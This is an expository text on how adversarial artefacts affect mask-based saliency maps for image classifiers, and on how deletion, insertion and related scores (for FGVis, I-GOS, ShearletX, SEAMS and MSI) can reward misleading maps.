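These were single examples, but in 2019 Wagner and colleagues measured how often an optimised mask can produce evidence for something that is not in the picture. Their method, FGVis (fine-grained visual explanations), gives each pixel a separate mask value for each colour channel and fills in what it masks with grey, the average colour of the training data.

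The test is to explain a class for which the image should contain no evidence. Wagner and colleagues took photographs whose true class the network predicted with a probability of at least 0.995, and chose the class with the lowest probability as the target. The search started from a mask of zeros, which gives a plain grey image, and restored parts of the photograph to raise the target's probability. They set the size penalty to zero to make the task easier. A method that doesn't create evidence should fail and return an almost empty picture.

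Without a defence, the search produced the target class for all 1,000 ImageNet images on all four networks. In one case, it turned a photograph of an agama lizard into an image that VGG16 classified as a limousine with probability 1. The mask values were so small that Wagner and colleagues multiplied them by seven to make the structures visible. The linear unit suggests why such small values can produce a chosen class. Raising the 5,000 inputs with positive weights from 0 to 0.05 gives a sum of +2.5 and a probability of 0.92, and raising the other 5,000 instead gives the opposite class the same probability.

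They then repeated the test with an all-black image instead of the photograph, using 998 ImageNet classes as targets. A mask can only blend this image with grey, so any shape in the result must come from the mask. Without the defence described below, the search again succeeded every time. The table gives the success rates with and without the defence.

| Network | Photographs, no defence | Photographs, defended | Black image, no defence | Black image, defended |
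|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 100% | 0.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| AlexNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 100% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% for VGG16 represents two images. The network gave the target class low confidence on both, and Wagner and colleagues assume that these photographs contained some real evidence for that class.

Faulty evidence can also affect explanations of the correct class, where it is harder to notice because a user who sees a few pixels on a correctly classified animal has little reason for suspicion. For the class "agama" on the lizard photograph, the undefended map was much sparser than the defended one. The researchers guess that the search had added structures that were not in the photograph, which let it reach a high probability with less of the lizard.

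### How the gradient filter works

The defence rests on a rule about the neurons inside the network. A neuron may be active on the altered image only as far as it was active on the original. Let h(x) be the output of a neuron for the original image and h(e) its output for the altered one. The rule is

- 0 ≤ h(e) ≤ h(x) if h(x) ≥ 0
- h(x) ≤ h(e) ≤ 0 if h(x) < 0

Most neurons in these networks use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, so only the first line matters for them. The neuron that measured differences between sky pixels had an output of 0 on the original image, so the rule limits its output to at most 0 and the mask can't create stripes that activate it.

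One could enforce the rule with another penalty term, but someone would have to choose its weight. One could also clip every neuron's output to the permitted range, but then the map would explain a modified network. Wagner and colleagues instead leave the network's outputs unchanged and modify the gradients that the search uses. The derivative of a clipping function is 1 inside the permitted range and 0 outside it, so they multiply the gradient passing back through each neuron by

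[h(e) ≤ max(0, h(x))] · [h(e) ≥ min(0, h(x))]

where a bracket equals 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Take a neuron whose output was 2 on the original image. If its output on the altered image is 1.5, the gradient passes through as usual. If it is 2.3, the gradient through that neuron becomes zero, and the search gains nothing from activating it further. The filter applies after every nonlinearity except the final classification layer and has no setting to tune.

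The filter assumes that each neuron indicates a feature at a location, such as an edge or part of an object, so keeping the neuron's output below its original value adds no features. It also assumes that an output of zero carries the least information. Neither assumption is exactly true. Some networks may use the absence of a feature as evidence, and the filter allows any feature to disappear.

The filter can therefore stop a search from adding features, but the search can still choose which ones to remove. The filter would do nothing for the linear unit, which has no hidden neurons, and the 500 hand-picked inputs that made that unit give a confident answer were all part of the original input. A search could be similarly selective with hidden neurons by suppressing those that count against a class. In the test, this evidently was not enough to produce the least likely class. It might be enough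 for a class that already has a fairly high probability, which the test did not cover.

The filter also doesn't pull an output back once it has passed its limit. The undefended runs show that masks producing the wrong class exist for every test image, so the defended figures show only that this search avoids them. That is useful for an attribution method, but it doesn't prove that the maps contain no faulty evidence. The method needs access to every layer, so it can't be used on models that give users access only to inputs and outputs.

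### Making artefacts harder to draw

Most other defences restrict the image changes that a mask can make. They were already in use when FGVis appeared, but Wagner and colleagues objected that their success usually depends on settings chosen by hand and that they make the map coarse or smooth.

A blurred copy of the image is the simplest defence. In a plain sky, the blurred pixels are also 0.8, so x_i − r_i is zero and no mask can create stripes there. But blurring removes some evidence poorly. Dabkowski and Gal give seashores and mountains as examples, since much of what identifies them is large, smooth shapes that survive blurring.

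The total variation penalty increases with the differences between neighbouring mask values, each of which Fong and Vedaldi raised to the third power. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbours then adds 1 to the penalty, while the same rise spread evenly over ten steps adds only 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01. But a jump of 0.05 adds only 0.000125, so the penalty is strong against bold stripes and weak against the faint patterns that an adversarial mask can use. Bold artefacts can also remain, as in the mask with marks in the sky. The settings listed for that mask include the same penalty weight as the main experiments, which used blur instead of a constant colour.

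Fong and Vedaldi therefore combined the penalty with a coarse mask. They optimised a grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarged it eightfold with smoothing, so the search adjusted 784 values instead of one for each of the 50,176 pixels. Such a grid cannot produce even faint one-pixel stripes. They also shifted the mask by a random distance of up to three pixels during the search. A one-pixel shift makes such stripes swap places, so a mask that depends on exact alignment performs badly on average.

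Fong and Vedaldi checked the result by simplifying the finished masks. For 5,000 images, they blurred the mask again, cut it into a region with a hard edge, and applied it with all three fill-ins. The class probability fell quickly with each fill-in, including two that the search had not used. An artefact tuned to one mask and one fill-in would be unlikely to survive these changes. The method performed poorly on very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the size and total variation penalties.

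Dabkowski and Gal objected that optimising a separate mask for each image risks overfitting to that image, and that the penalty needed to prevent this makes masks blurry. They instead trained a second network on 250,000 ImageNet images to produce masks. The objective rewards a high class probability when the marked region is kept and a low one when it is removed, and it penalises large or rough masks. They filled the removed parts with a blurred copy of the image half of the time and with a random colour plus noise otherwise, so that the network could not adapt to one fill-in. Producing artefacts for all these images with a single set of weights is much harder than finding one for a single image, although Dabkowski and Gal concede that it remains possible.

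The trained masking network handles more than a hundred images per second and produces sharp masks, but they may not show what the classifier used. The network starts from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, so it may have learned to outline whatever object belongs to the requested class. Its best localisation error was 36.7%, close to the 34.3% of a system trained on labelled boxes. Good object outlines would account for that result at least as well as faithful explanations would.

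To judge the masks, Dabkowski and Gal cropped the image instead of masking it. They took the smallest rectangle that contained the salient region, resized it and gave it to the classifier. Their score is log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p), where a is the crop's share of the image area and p is the class probability; lower is better. A crop of a quarter of the image with a probability of 0.9 scores −1.28. The crop contains no patterns drawn by the mask, but it includes the non-salient parts of the rectangle, and resizing can distort the object.

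### Fixing the area of the mask

Penalties also require weighting a class score, an area and a measure of smoothness, which have no common unit. Different weights produce different masks, and the objective gives a user no basis for deciding which one to believe. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) aims to remove this problem.

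Their method fixes the mask's area in advance, say at 10% of the image, and looks for the mask that gives the highest class score among those with a guaranteed level of smoothness. It repeats the search for areas from 5% to 80% and reports the smallest area at which the mask matches the score of the whole image.

To enforce the area, the method sorts all mask values and compares them with the ideal list, which has zeros for the part to remove and ones for the part to keep. The penalty is the sum of squared differences. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the ideal list is eight zeros and two ones. A mask with the value 0.2 everywhere has the same total, but its penalty is 8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.8² = 1.6, which Fong and colleagues multiply by at least 300. Unlike the ordinary size penalty, this one distinguishes a slight change across many pixels from the complete removal of a few.

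The mask is made smooth by replacing each point of a rough mask with a small hill and taking the height of the tallest hill at each pixel. This keeps an isolated 1 at 1, with gentle slopes around it, whereas ordinary blurring would reduce it to a much lower value. The finished mask can't be steeper than the hills, whatever rough mask the search produces.

Even these masks can raise a score above that of the full photograph. In a picture of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image and blurring the rest gave a higher score than the original. The blur may have removed distracting background or evidence for other animals, or the mask may have added evidence that the photograph lacked. The score alone isn't enough to tell which happened. The search for a mask takes 1,600 steps, and when other researchers later timed the method, one explanation took 11.61 seconds, compared with 0.13 seconds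 for Grad-CAM.

### Real detail that a smooth mask cannot show

Requiring the mask to be smooth prevents artefacts by excluding fine patterns, including real ones. For example, if a fence has wires two pixels wide with ten-pixel gaps, a mask that needs ten pixels to go from 1 to 0 cannot keep the wires and remove the gaps. The map will show a patch covering both the fence and whatever is behind it, even if the network used only the wires.

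FGVis has no smoothness constraint, and its map for a photograph of a fence consists mostly of fence pixels. Medical images offer a better test because experts have marked the relevant details. Wagner and colleagues trained a network to detect diabetic eye disease and compared its maps with lesions that four experts had marked in 89 retinal images. The table gives the share of images in which a method found a type of lesion that was present. The earlier method uses class activation maps, which are coarse. The overlap is how closely a highlighted region had to match the experts' region to count.

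| Lesion | Class activation maps, 50% overlap | FGVis, 50% overlap | FGVis, 25% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haemorrhages | 97.2% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Hard exudates | 93.3% | 81.6% | 94.7% |
| Soft exudates | 81.8% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| Small red dots | 50% | 86.0% | 88.4% |

Wagner and colleagues prefer the 25% criterion because the experts' outlines are coarse and their own FGVis maps are fine-grained. At equal overlap, the coarse maps did better on the three larger kinds of lesion. The small red dots cover only a few pixels each, and FGVis found them in 86% of images, compared with half for the coarse maps. A coarse map may therefore be good enough for large features but miss small ones that decide a diagnosis.

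Another result supports the view that FGVis can pick up real evidence. Its maps for school buses kept the yellow paint, while its maps for minivans mostly kept edges. Wagner and colleagues then swapped the colour channels of whole photographs, without any mask. Only 8.3% of the 42 correctly classified school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the 21 minivans, so the network did depend on the colour of the buses, as the maps had suggested.

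### Masks that fade edges instead of pixels

Another way to avoid choosing between smooth masks and artefacts is to mask something other than pixels. *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers* (Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) applies the mask to wavelet coefficients. A wavelet transform represents an image as a coarse version plus details at several scales, and each coefficient measures the detail at one place, scale and direction. The paper's method, CartoonX, multiplies every coefficient by a mask value and converts the result back into a picture.

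In the simplest wavelet transform, a row of four sky pixels at 0.8 has an average of 0.8 and detail coefficients of zero. Multiplying zero by any mask value gives zero, so a mask on these coefficients cannot add stripes to a plain sky. A row of 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 has one non-zero detail coefficient, for the step in the middle. A mask value of 0.5 halves that coefficient and changes the row to 0.65, 0.65, 0.35, 0.35, which has a fainter edge in the same place.

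*A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) warns readers of CartoonX maps that the mask is optimised to be sparse in wavelet coefficients, not in pixels. A single coarse coefficient can fill a large area of the image, so the size of a visible patch is a poor measure of its importance.

Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*, found that CartoonX left blurry areas that were hard to interpret. ShearletX, their successor to CartoonX, adds a penalty on the brightness that remains in the picture. It also replaces wavelets with shearlets, which are elongated and come in many orientations, so a few can describe a long edge. They use the name WaveletX for the same method with wavelets.

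A mask that multiplies an image's shearlet coefficients by values between 0 and 1 provably cannot create edges in a continuous image. As the scale gets finer, the coefficients shrink very fast at a smooth point and slowly at an edge. The mask cannot make coefficients larger, so a smooth point stays smooth. Real images have a finest scale, the pixel, so the proof is only a guide to how the method behaves on them. The proof also applies only to the picture shown to the user, not to the version the network receives during the search, in which random noise replaces the removed coefficients.

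To check actual images, Kolek and colleagues defined a hallucination score, which is the number of edge pixels in the explanation that are not edges in the photograph, divided by the photograph's total edge pixels. If a photograph has 1,000 edge pixels and its explanation adds 200 new ones, the score is 0.2. For one photograph of a barn, a pixel mask without smoothness constraints produced a different barn, with edges that the photograph did not contain. At a glance, that explanation might seem successful because it shows the right object.

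On 500 ImageNet images and a ResNet18, unconstrained pixel masks had extremely high hallucination scores, while Fong and colleagues' smooth masks scored near zero. ShearletX and WaveletX scored moderately higher than the smooth masks on average, but their worst cases were far below those of the unconstrained masks. Kolek and colleagues also divided the class probability that each explanation retained by the amount of image information it retained. The unconstrained masks scored highest on one version of this measure, but Kolek and colleagues disqualified them because they added edges that were not in the original images. A measure that rewards high probability from little information can therefore favour masks that add such edges.

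The hallucination score counts only edges that its edge detector finds, so it might miss a pattern as faint as the one that produced the limousine. It also doesn't cover how a mask selects among real edges. In one photograph, the network misclassified some clothes hangers as a crab, and ShearletX returned a picture in which the crab is visible. The picture may accurately show why the network made the mistake, but a search that can choose freely among the many edges of a cluttered photograph might also assemble a crab from lines that the network had never combined. The least-likely-class test would help distinguish these possibilities. ShearletX is also slow, taking 54.26 seconds per image in the same timing test where smooth masks took 11.61 and WaveletX took 7.99.

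### Using an adversarial perturbation as the explanation

All of these methods treat adversarial effects as contamination. Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, instead try to make the attack informative. They point out that it is reasonable to ask what small change to an image would have led to a different label, and that an adversarial example answers this question. In lending, a similar answer might be that a higher income would have secured the loan. But the smallest change that gives a photograph of a bird a different label is usually spread over the whole picture instead of altering the bird.

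They see two causes. One is the sum of many tiny changes, as in the linear unit. The other is that a change can grow as it passes through the layers. If each of 16 layers doubled it, it would end up 65,536 times as large. Ordinary attacks exploit directions in which this growth is strongest, and Elliott and colleagues block them by penalising changes inside the network. They look for an altered image x′ that minimises

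(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ Σ_l ‖C_l(x′) − C_l(x)‖² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

M is the original class's score minus the highest score of any other class. It is negative once the label has changed, and the target T is −2. C_l is the output of layer l, so the middle term, known as a perceptual loss, measures how much the network's intermediate outputs have changed. The last term keeps the pixel changes small. The saliency map shows the size of the change at each pixel, usually after some blurring. The method uses no mask or fill-in value.

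The perceptual loss resembles the gradient filter in FGVis, since both compare activations on the altered image with those on the original. The filter lets activations fall but stops them from rising above their original values, whereas the perceptual loss penalises large drops as heavily as large rises.

With this penalty, the changes remain invisible to people but concentrate on objects. In a test that compares a box drawn around the map's main region with a box around the object, the error fell from 46% to 43%, and to 41% when Elliott and colleagues also multiplied the map by the gradient. The best competing methods they tested had an error of 44%. These differences are modest, and they used 1,000 of the 2,000 test images to choose which layers to penalise. They also chose different layers for different tests, so no single fixed method produced all the good results. Some maps marked neighbours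 of the object, such as children near a tricycle or people in front of a mountain. Elliott and colleagues list these as failures, although the classifier may have used those people as evidence.

They also computed deletion and insertion scores on a VGG19 network.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation without perceptual loss, no blur | 0.10 | 0.42 |
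| Perturbation with perceptual loss, no blur | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Perturbation with perceptual loss, strongest blur | 0.12 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The first row is an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which Elliott and colleagues consider a poor explanation. It had the worst insertion score of all the maps they compared, but it beat both Grad-CAM and RISE on the deletion test.

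## How a misleading map can earn a good deletion score

Elliott and colleagues' ordinary adversarial perturbation could beat Grad-CAM and RISE on the deletion test because the test measures only how early the class probability falls, and an attack also lowers that probability.

Suppose a network's scores are 4 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 1 for "fox". Greying out the dog's face might lower the dog score to 1.3, while greying out scattered pixels might create a speckled texture that raises the cat score to 5. Either change lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.84 to 0.27. A map that highlights the face and a map that highlights the scattered pixels therefore get the same credit for that step, although greying out the scattered pixels removed none of the network's evidence for "dog".

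The insertion test can distinguish the two maps. If we restore only the face on a blurred background, the network may well recognise a dog. If we restore only the scattered pixels, the dog probability will probably stay low until much more of the image is restored.

### When the search and the test measure the same thing

Fong and Vedaldi's search for a deletion mask minimises the class probability f_c(e) plus a penalty on the amount removed. The deletion score is roughly the average of the same probability over a series of images with more and more pixels replaced:

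deletion score ≈ (1/K) Σ_k f_c(e_k)

Suppose a search finds a set of pixels, 5% of the image, whose replacement lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.02. A map that ranks those pixels first has a deletion curve that drops to 0.02 within the first 5% of removals. If the drop is steady and the curve then stays at 0.02, the area under it is 0.05 × 0.46 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.042. The map would get this excellent score whether or not those pixels contained any evidence.

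The search can fade a pixel slightly, whereas the test replaces it completely, so a faint pattern that depends on exact mask values may lose its effect in the test. The test also averages over the whole curve. But when the search and the test use the same network and fill-in value, a method that searches for a deletion mask has a large advantage over one that doesn't. Qi and colleagues, who developed such a method, warn that the deletion score is not enough on its own because adversarial attacks can also do well on it.

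### I-GOS with and without its defences

I-GOS updates the mask using the average gradient at 20 points between the current mask and one that replaces the whole image. It uses the full-image mask because that mask is already known to give a very low probability. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the gradient at the current mask, which can lead to a poor local solution. On ResNet50, I-GOS took about 6 seconds per image, compared with 17 for Fong and Vedaldi's masks.

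To guard against adversarial masks, Qi and colleagues used a blurred fill-in and a total variation penalty, and added random noise to the image at each of the 20 points. They could also optimise a coarse mask and enlarge it. They tested the maps on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with the same heavily blurred image as the fill-in for both scores. The table gives results for VGG19 and maps of 224 by 224 values, one per pixel.

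| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 |
| I-GOS without the smoothness penalty | 0.0308 | 0.3712 |
| I-GOS without noise | 0.0559 | 0.4194 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's masks | 0.0482 | 0.4158 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0663 | 0.2551 |
| RISE | 0.1082 | 0.5139 |

Removing the smoothness penalty from I-GOS improved its deletion score by 8% but lowered its insertion score by 29%. Anyone who compared these methods by deletion score alone would have chosen I-GOS without the penalty.

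Qi and colleagues conclude that the penalty is important for avoiding adversarial masks. That is the most likely explanation, though the scores don't prove it. A mask without the penalty is also more scattered, and scattered pixels give the network less surrounding context when the insertion test restores them, which could explain some of the fall in insertion. On a grid of 28 by 28 values, where each mask value covers a block of pixels, removing the penalty again lowered both scores, but insertion fell much less. Deletion fell from 0.0899 to 0.0841 and insertion from 0.5701 to 0.5181.

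The strength of the penalties also affects the scores. On the coarse grid, Qi and colleagues tried three settings, making the size and smoothness penalties ten times stronger each time. The deletion score worsened from 0.0825 to 0.0861 and then 0.0899, while insertion improved from 0.5418 to 0.5624 and then 0.5701. They used the strongest setting for their main results, accepting a worse deletion score than they could have reported. For Fong and Vedaldi's masks, however, the same changes made both scores worse.

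### A map can have this problem without any search

Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline image by the average gradient along a straight line between the baseline and the photograph, without optimising a mask. It still beat RISE on deletion, 0.0663 against 0.1082, but scored about half as high on insertion, 0.2551 against 0.5139. The pattern was the same on ResNet50, with 0.0907 against 0.1196 for deletion and 0.2921 against 0.5637 for insertion.

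Qi and colleagues attribute the poor insertion score to the method marking pixels unrelated to the class. With a grey baseline, it tends to mark very light and very dark pixels wherever they occur, because these differ most from grey. This explains the insertion score but not why the deletion score was so good.

One possible reason is that the gradient picks out pixels to which the network is very sensitive, so changing them easily disrupts it. An experiment in *What Pixels Are Enough?* fits this explanation. The paper introduces SEAMS, a method that searches for pixels sufficient to preserve an output, and tests how often attacks succeed when they can change only the 5% of pixels that a map ranks highest. With changes of up to 8/255 per value, attacks on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 succeeded in 98.8% of cases using Integrated Gradients' pixels and 85.2% using SEAMS's. On a second transformer,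 the figures were 71.8% and 56.5%. Integrated Gradients had the highest rate of the six methods on both networks. However, the experiment had no control with random pixels and used different networks from Qi and colleagues' experiment, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

### Noise, broken legs and a flat curve

Qi and colleagues count noise among their defences against adversarial masks, but removing it from I-GOS at full resolution worsened the deletion score as well as the insertion score. Deletion rose from 0.0336 to 0.0559, and insertion fell from 0.5246 to 0.4194. A mask tuned to exact pixel values may not work as well once the test replaces whole pixels. On the coarse grid, removing the noise had little effect, and the deletion score improved slightly, to 0.0872.

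Qi and colleagues illustrate the role of noise with a photograph of a daddy longlegs. With noise, the map covered the full length of the animal's legs. Without it, the map covered only parts of them, and the insertion score was worse. They suggest that breaking each leg may have been enough to reduce the network's confidence. If so, blurring a short stretch of each leg is an efficient way to lower the deletion score, but showing only those stretches gives the network a few disconnected fragments.

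It is debatable whether such a map is wrong. The gaps are on the legs, and the network evidently relies on the legs being continuous, so the broken legs may accurately show which small change would stop it from recognising the animal. But most people would read the map as showing what the network used to recognise the animal, and it shows that poorly.

I-GOS also failed on some images despite its defences. In one case, which Qi and colleagues describe as an adversarial mask, the insertion curve did not rise until the test had restored almost every pixel. They found that methods of this kind usually work badly when the network's confidence is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use saliency maps to investigate a model's mistakes.

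A nearly flat insertion curve can also reveal that the input has been attacked. Qi and colleagues altered photographs so that VGG19 gave them a wrong label, then used I-GOS to explain that label. In their examples, the network gave the wrong label again only after the test had restored almost the entire altered image. With ordinary photographs, restoring a small part was often enough to produce the correct label. The attack had spread its changes over the whole picture, so no small region was enough to reproduce the wrong label.

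### The deletion score of FGVis

Wagner and colleagues reported a much better deletion score for FGVis than for earlier methods. On ResNet50 it scored 0.0644, compared with 0.1076 for RISE, the best of the others, and on VGG16 it scored 0.0636 against 0.0980. They attribute the improvement to the fine detail in FGVis's maps, since the competing maps were coarse.

Wagner and colleagues' procedure makes a low score likely for another reason. FGVis searches for a mask that lowers the class probability, and they tried up to four penalty weights until the probability fell below 2% of its original value. They then ranked the pixels by the finished mask and replaced them with grey, the same fill-in value used in the search. A mask from a successful search should score well on this test whether it removed evidence or exploited a weakness in the network. The scores for RISE, LIME, Grad-CAM and the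 sliding window came from Petsiuk and colleagues' paper, and none of these methods optimises a deletion mask.

Wagner and colleagues did not report insertion scores for this experiment, so it lacks the comparison that exposed the problem in I-GOS. The gradient filter in FGVis is a reason to think that its masks are better than undefended ones. But Wagner and colleagues tested the filter on searches that add pixels to a grey image to create a wrong class. They did not measure how well it prevents faulty evidence in the opposite search, which removes pixels from the photograph and produced the maps for the deletion experiment. The filter also works only during the search. When the deletion test paints scattered pixels grey, nothing prevents the resulting image from activating neurons that were inactive on the photograph.

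The FGVis maps may still be accurate. The network may depend on thin edges, which a fine map can remove with very few pixels but a coarse map cannot. The maps' success with small red dots in retinal images makes this plausible. One could test it by computing the deletion and insertion scores for FGVis with and without its gradient filter. If removing the filter left the deletion score unchanged or improved it, but sharply lowered the insertion score, the filter would be helping FGVis as the smoothness penalty helped I-GOS, and the deletion score would be a poor measure of that benefit.

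### What the insertion score catches and what it misses

Qi and colleagues recommend judging a map by deletion and insertion together. They argue that a good insertion score indicates that a mask is not adversarial, because an attack usually lowers the class probability through irrelevant parts of the image. They add that insertion alone does not identify blurry masks that cover more than they need to.

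Combining the two scores works in their own experiment. The insertion score minus the deletion score is 0.491 for I-GOS, 0.406 for RISE, 0.340 for I-GOS without the smoothness penalty and 0.189 for Integrated Gradients. I-GOS without the smoothness penalty, which had the best score on deletion alone, now ranks below RISE.

Whether the insertion score offers this protection depends on how the map was made. A search for a deletion mask doesn't optimize insertion, so a good insertion score is partly independent evidence. It isn't independent when the method searches for pixels that preserve a class. When Chefer and colleagues ran Carter and colleagues' gradient-based search for sufficient input subsets with arbitrary target labels, such as "shovel", it found subsets that gave those labels more than 90% confidence. If exactly those pixels were restored first, with the same fill-in value that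 the search had used, the insertion curve for "shovel" would reach 90% once they were all in place. An attack can then score well on insertion for the same reason that it does on deletion.

Insertion scores also depend on how coarse a map is. I-GOS's insertion score rose from 0.5246 with a value for every pixel to 0.6387 with a 14 by 14 grid, while its deletion score rose from 0.0336 to 0.1213. Each step on the coarse grid restores a larger piece of the image, with more context. Qi and colleagues therefore caution that an insertion score a few percentage points lower at high resolution doesn't mean the map is worse. The same caution would apply to an insertion score for FGVis.

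On some images, even an accurate map can score poorly on either insertion or deletion. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a retrospective by the group behind I-GOS, reports that for a significant number of images, the classifier can reach a confident prediction in several ways. If a photograph shows two dogs, a map that highlights one whole dog should do well on insertion and badly on deletion, while a map that highlights the eyes of both may do the reverse.

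Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, show an example in which the marked and unmarked parts of an image each lead to the correct prediction. The mask correctly shows one set of evidence, yet its deletion score is poor. They suspect that this also affected their results on CIFAR-10. Their method, LAX, trains a small network to produce maps that preserve the correct prediction. It beat Grad-CAM on insertion, 0.739 against 0.637, but lost on deletion, where lower is better, 0.581 against 0.384. Images with several sufficient regions would explain this, but a method trained to preserve a prediction should have an advantage on insertion anyway.

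### Two masks with almost the same scores

Insertion and deletion scores can also be nearly the same for two obviously different maps. Singh and colleagues compared two masks for the same handwritten digit on a noisy background. One marked about a quarter of the image and the other marked 89%. Their insertion scores were 0.981 and 0.986, and both had a deletion score of 0.118.

Imagine two saliency maps of an image divided into four patches. One map gives the patches the values 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other gives them 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The first map has one bright patch, while the second is bright almost everywhere. But both rank the patches in the same order, and the usual tests use only the order. Singh and colleagues computed the figures above by revealing or hiding pixels above successive map values, which could in principle affect the scores. When they changed a fixed share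 of the pixels at each step, both masks scored exactly 0.889 on insertion and 0.164 on deletion.

They propose a score called Minimality-Sufficiency Integration (MSI), which subtracts a penalty for size:

MSI = ½[(S − S′) + (A_show − A_hide)] − P

A threshold divides the map into marked and unmarked pixels. S is the model's accuracy with only the marked pixels visible, and S′ is its accuracy with only the unmarked pixels visible. A_show and A_hide are averages over truncated insertion and deletion curves, and P is the marked share of the image. The tight mask gets 0.864 − 0.247 = 0.617, and the loose one gets 0.868 − 0.887 = −0.019.

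MSI fixes the problem of size but has limitations. If an object fills most of a photograph and the network uses all of it, an accurate map still receives the full size penalty. The score also depends on the threshold, which Singh and colleagues suggest choosing separately for each model and dataset to maximize MSI. They intend MSI to handle images with several sufficient regions, but if the marked and unmarked pixels each give a correct prediction, S − S′ is zero, so a map that marks only one of two dogs would still lose points for being incomplete.

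LAX had an MSI score of 0.582 on the handwritten digits, while the best competing method scored 0.128. But Singh and colleagues designed LAX's training objective to approximate what MSI measures, so this comparison has the same weakness as using a deletion score to judge a deletion mask.

### How SEAMS reports the two scores

SEAMS optimises a mask so that the network's output on the altered image stays close to its output on the original. It replaces unmarked pixels with a mixture of blur and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph, and it penalises the size of the mask. For the class probability of ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer, *What Pixels Are Enough?* reports an insertion score of 0.822 and a deletion score of 0.257, a gap of 0.565. These figures come from a comparison of different outputs that SEAMS can preserve, which doesn't include competing methods.

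In the comparison with other methods, the deletion test removes the least relevant pixels first. Removing the lowest-ranked 80% leaves the same image as restoring the top 20% in the insertion test, provided both tests use the same fill-in value. The paper uses the mean colour for both, so the tests go through the same images in opposite directions, except at the ends of the range. Agreement between the two tests is therefore not independent support.

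Other tests in the appendix do remove the most relevant pixels first, using ROAD, which fills removed pixels with noisy estimates based on their neighbours. The table shows scores for some of the methods on ViT-B/16, on a scale of 0 to 100. DAVE and LeGrad are attribution methods for vision transformers, and iGOS++ is the successor to I-GOS.

| Method | Least relevant removed first (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Most relevant removed first, with ROAD (lower is better) |
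|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 68.1 | 64.9 | 39.7 |
| DAVE | 61.9 | 57.7 | 64.7 |
| iGOS++ | 59.3 | 53.2 | 27.4 |
| LeGrad | 56.4 | 50.0 | 23.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.0 | 47.0 | 51.2 |

The first two columns of scores rank the methods in the same order, as expected. In the last column, LeGrad and iGOS++ are well ahead of SEAMS, which came fourth out of ten methods on this network. The change of fill-in value only partly explains this. When the researchers used ROAD and removed the least relevant pixels first, SEAMS came second.

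The difference makes sense because SEAMS looks for regions that are enough to preserve the prediction. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, it tends to mark only one or a few strawberries, and removing them leaves the rest of the basket. The rank in the last column therefore doesn't prove that the maps are misleading, but a reader who saw only the two tests labelled deletion and insertion would think that SEAMS had won both.

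The paper also addresses the concern that SEAMS masks are scored with the same network they were optimised on. Its researchers kept the top 10% of pixels from each mask, filled in the rest with ROAD and measured the class probability on 100 images. Masks optimised on ViT-S/16 kept 58.8% probability on that network and 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network not used in the search. Masks optimised on ConvNeXt-Tiny kept 67.7% on that network and 60.3% on ViT-S/16. If the masks worked only by exploiting one network's weaknesses, the probability should have dropped much more on the other network.

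These figures are less impressive beside the control, a random scatter of 10% of the pixels, which kept 51.6% probability on ViT-S/16 and 43.9% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Random pixels do this well because ROAD can reconstruct much of a photograph from evenly spread pixels, so the network receives far more of the image than the tenth that the map selected.

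## How fill-in values and mask shapes change the score

A deletion score can mislead even when nobody has optimised the map against the network, because the test has to alter the image. The choice of fill-in value favours some attribution methods over others. The altered images also differ from the training data, and the shape of the removed area can reveal the class.

### Two pixels and two fill-ins

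A linear model is enough to show the effect of the fill-in value. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) compare attribution methods on a model with output f(x) = w·x + b. The plain gradient map gives each pixel its weight, w_i. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, produces the same map because a linear model has the same gradient everywhere. Gradient-times-input gives each pixel w_i·x_i, its weight multiplied by its value. RISE, a sliding black window, and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline all rank the pixels in the same order as gradient-times-input.

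With a fill-in value of zero, replacing pixel i lowers the output by exactly w_i·x_i. The deletion score is lowest when the largest drops come first, so gradient-times-input gets the lowest possible score. If the test instead darkens each selected pixel by a random amount between 0 and 1, the average drop is 0.5·w_i regardless of the pixel's value, and the plain gradient gets the lowest possible average score.

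Suppose b is zero, the first pixel has weight 4 and value 0.2, and the second has weight 2 and value 0.9. The plain gradient ranks the first pixel higher (4 versus 2), while gradient-times-input ranks the second higher (1.8 versus 0.8). The table shows the model's average output as pixels are changed in the order each map ranks them.

| Fill-in | Map | Start | After one pixel | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
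| Zero | Gradient-times-input | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Zero | Plain gradient | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Random darkening | Gradient-times-input | 2.6 | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| Random darkening | Plain gradient | 2.6 | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The model and both maps stay the same throughout, yet gradient-times-input wins with one fill-in and loses with the other.

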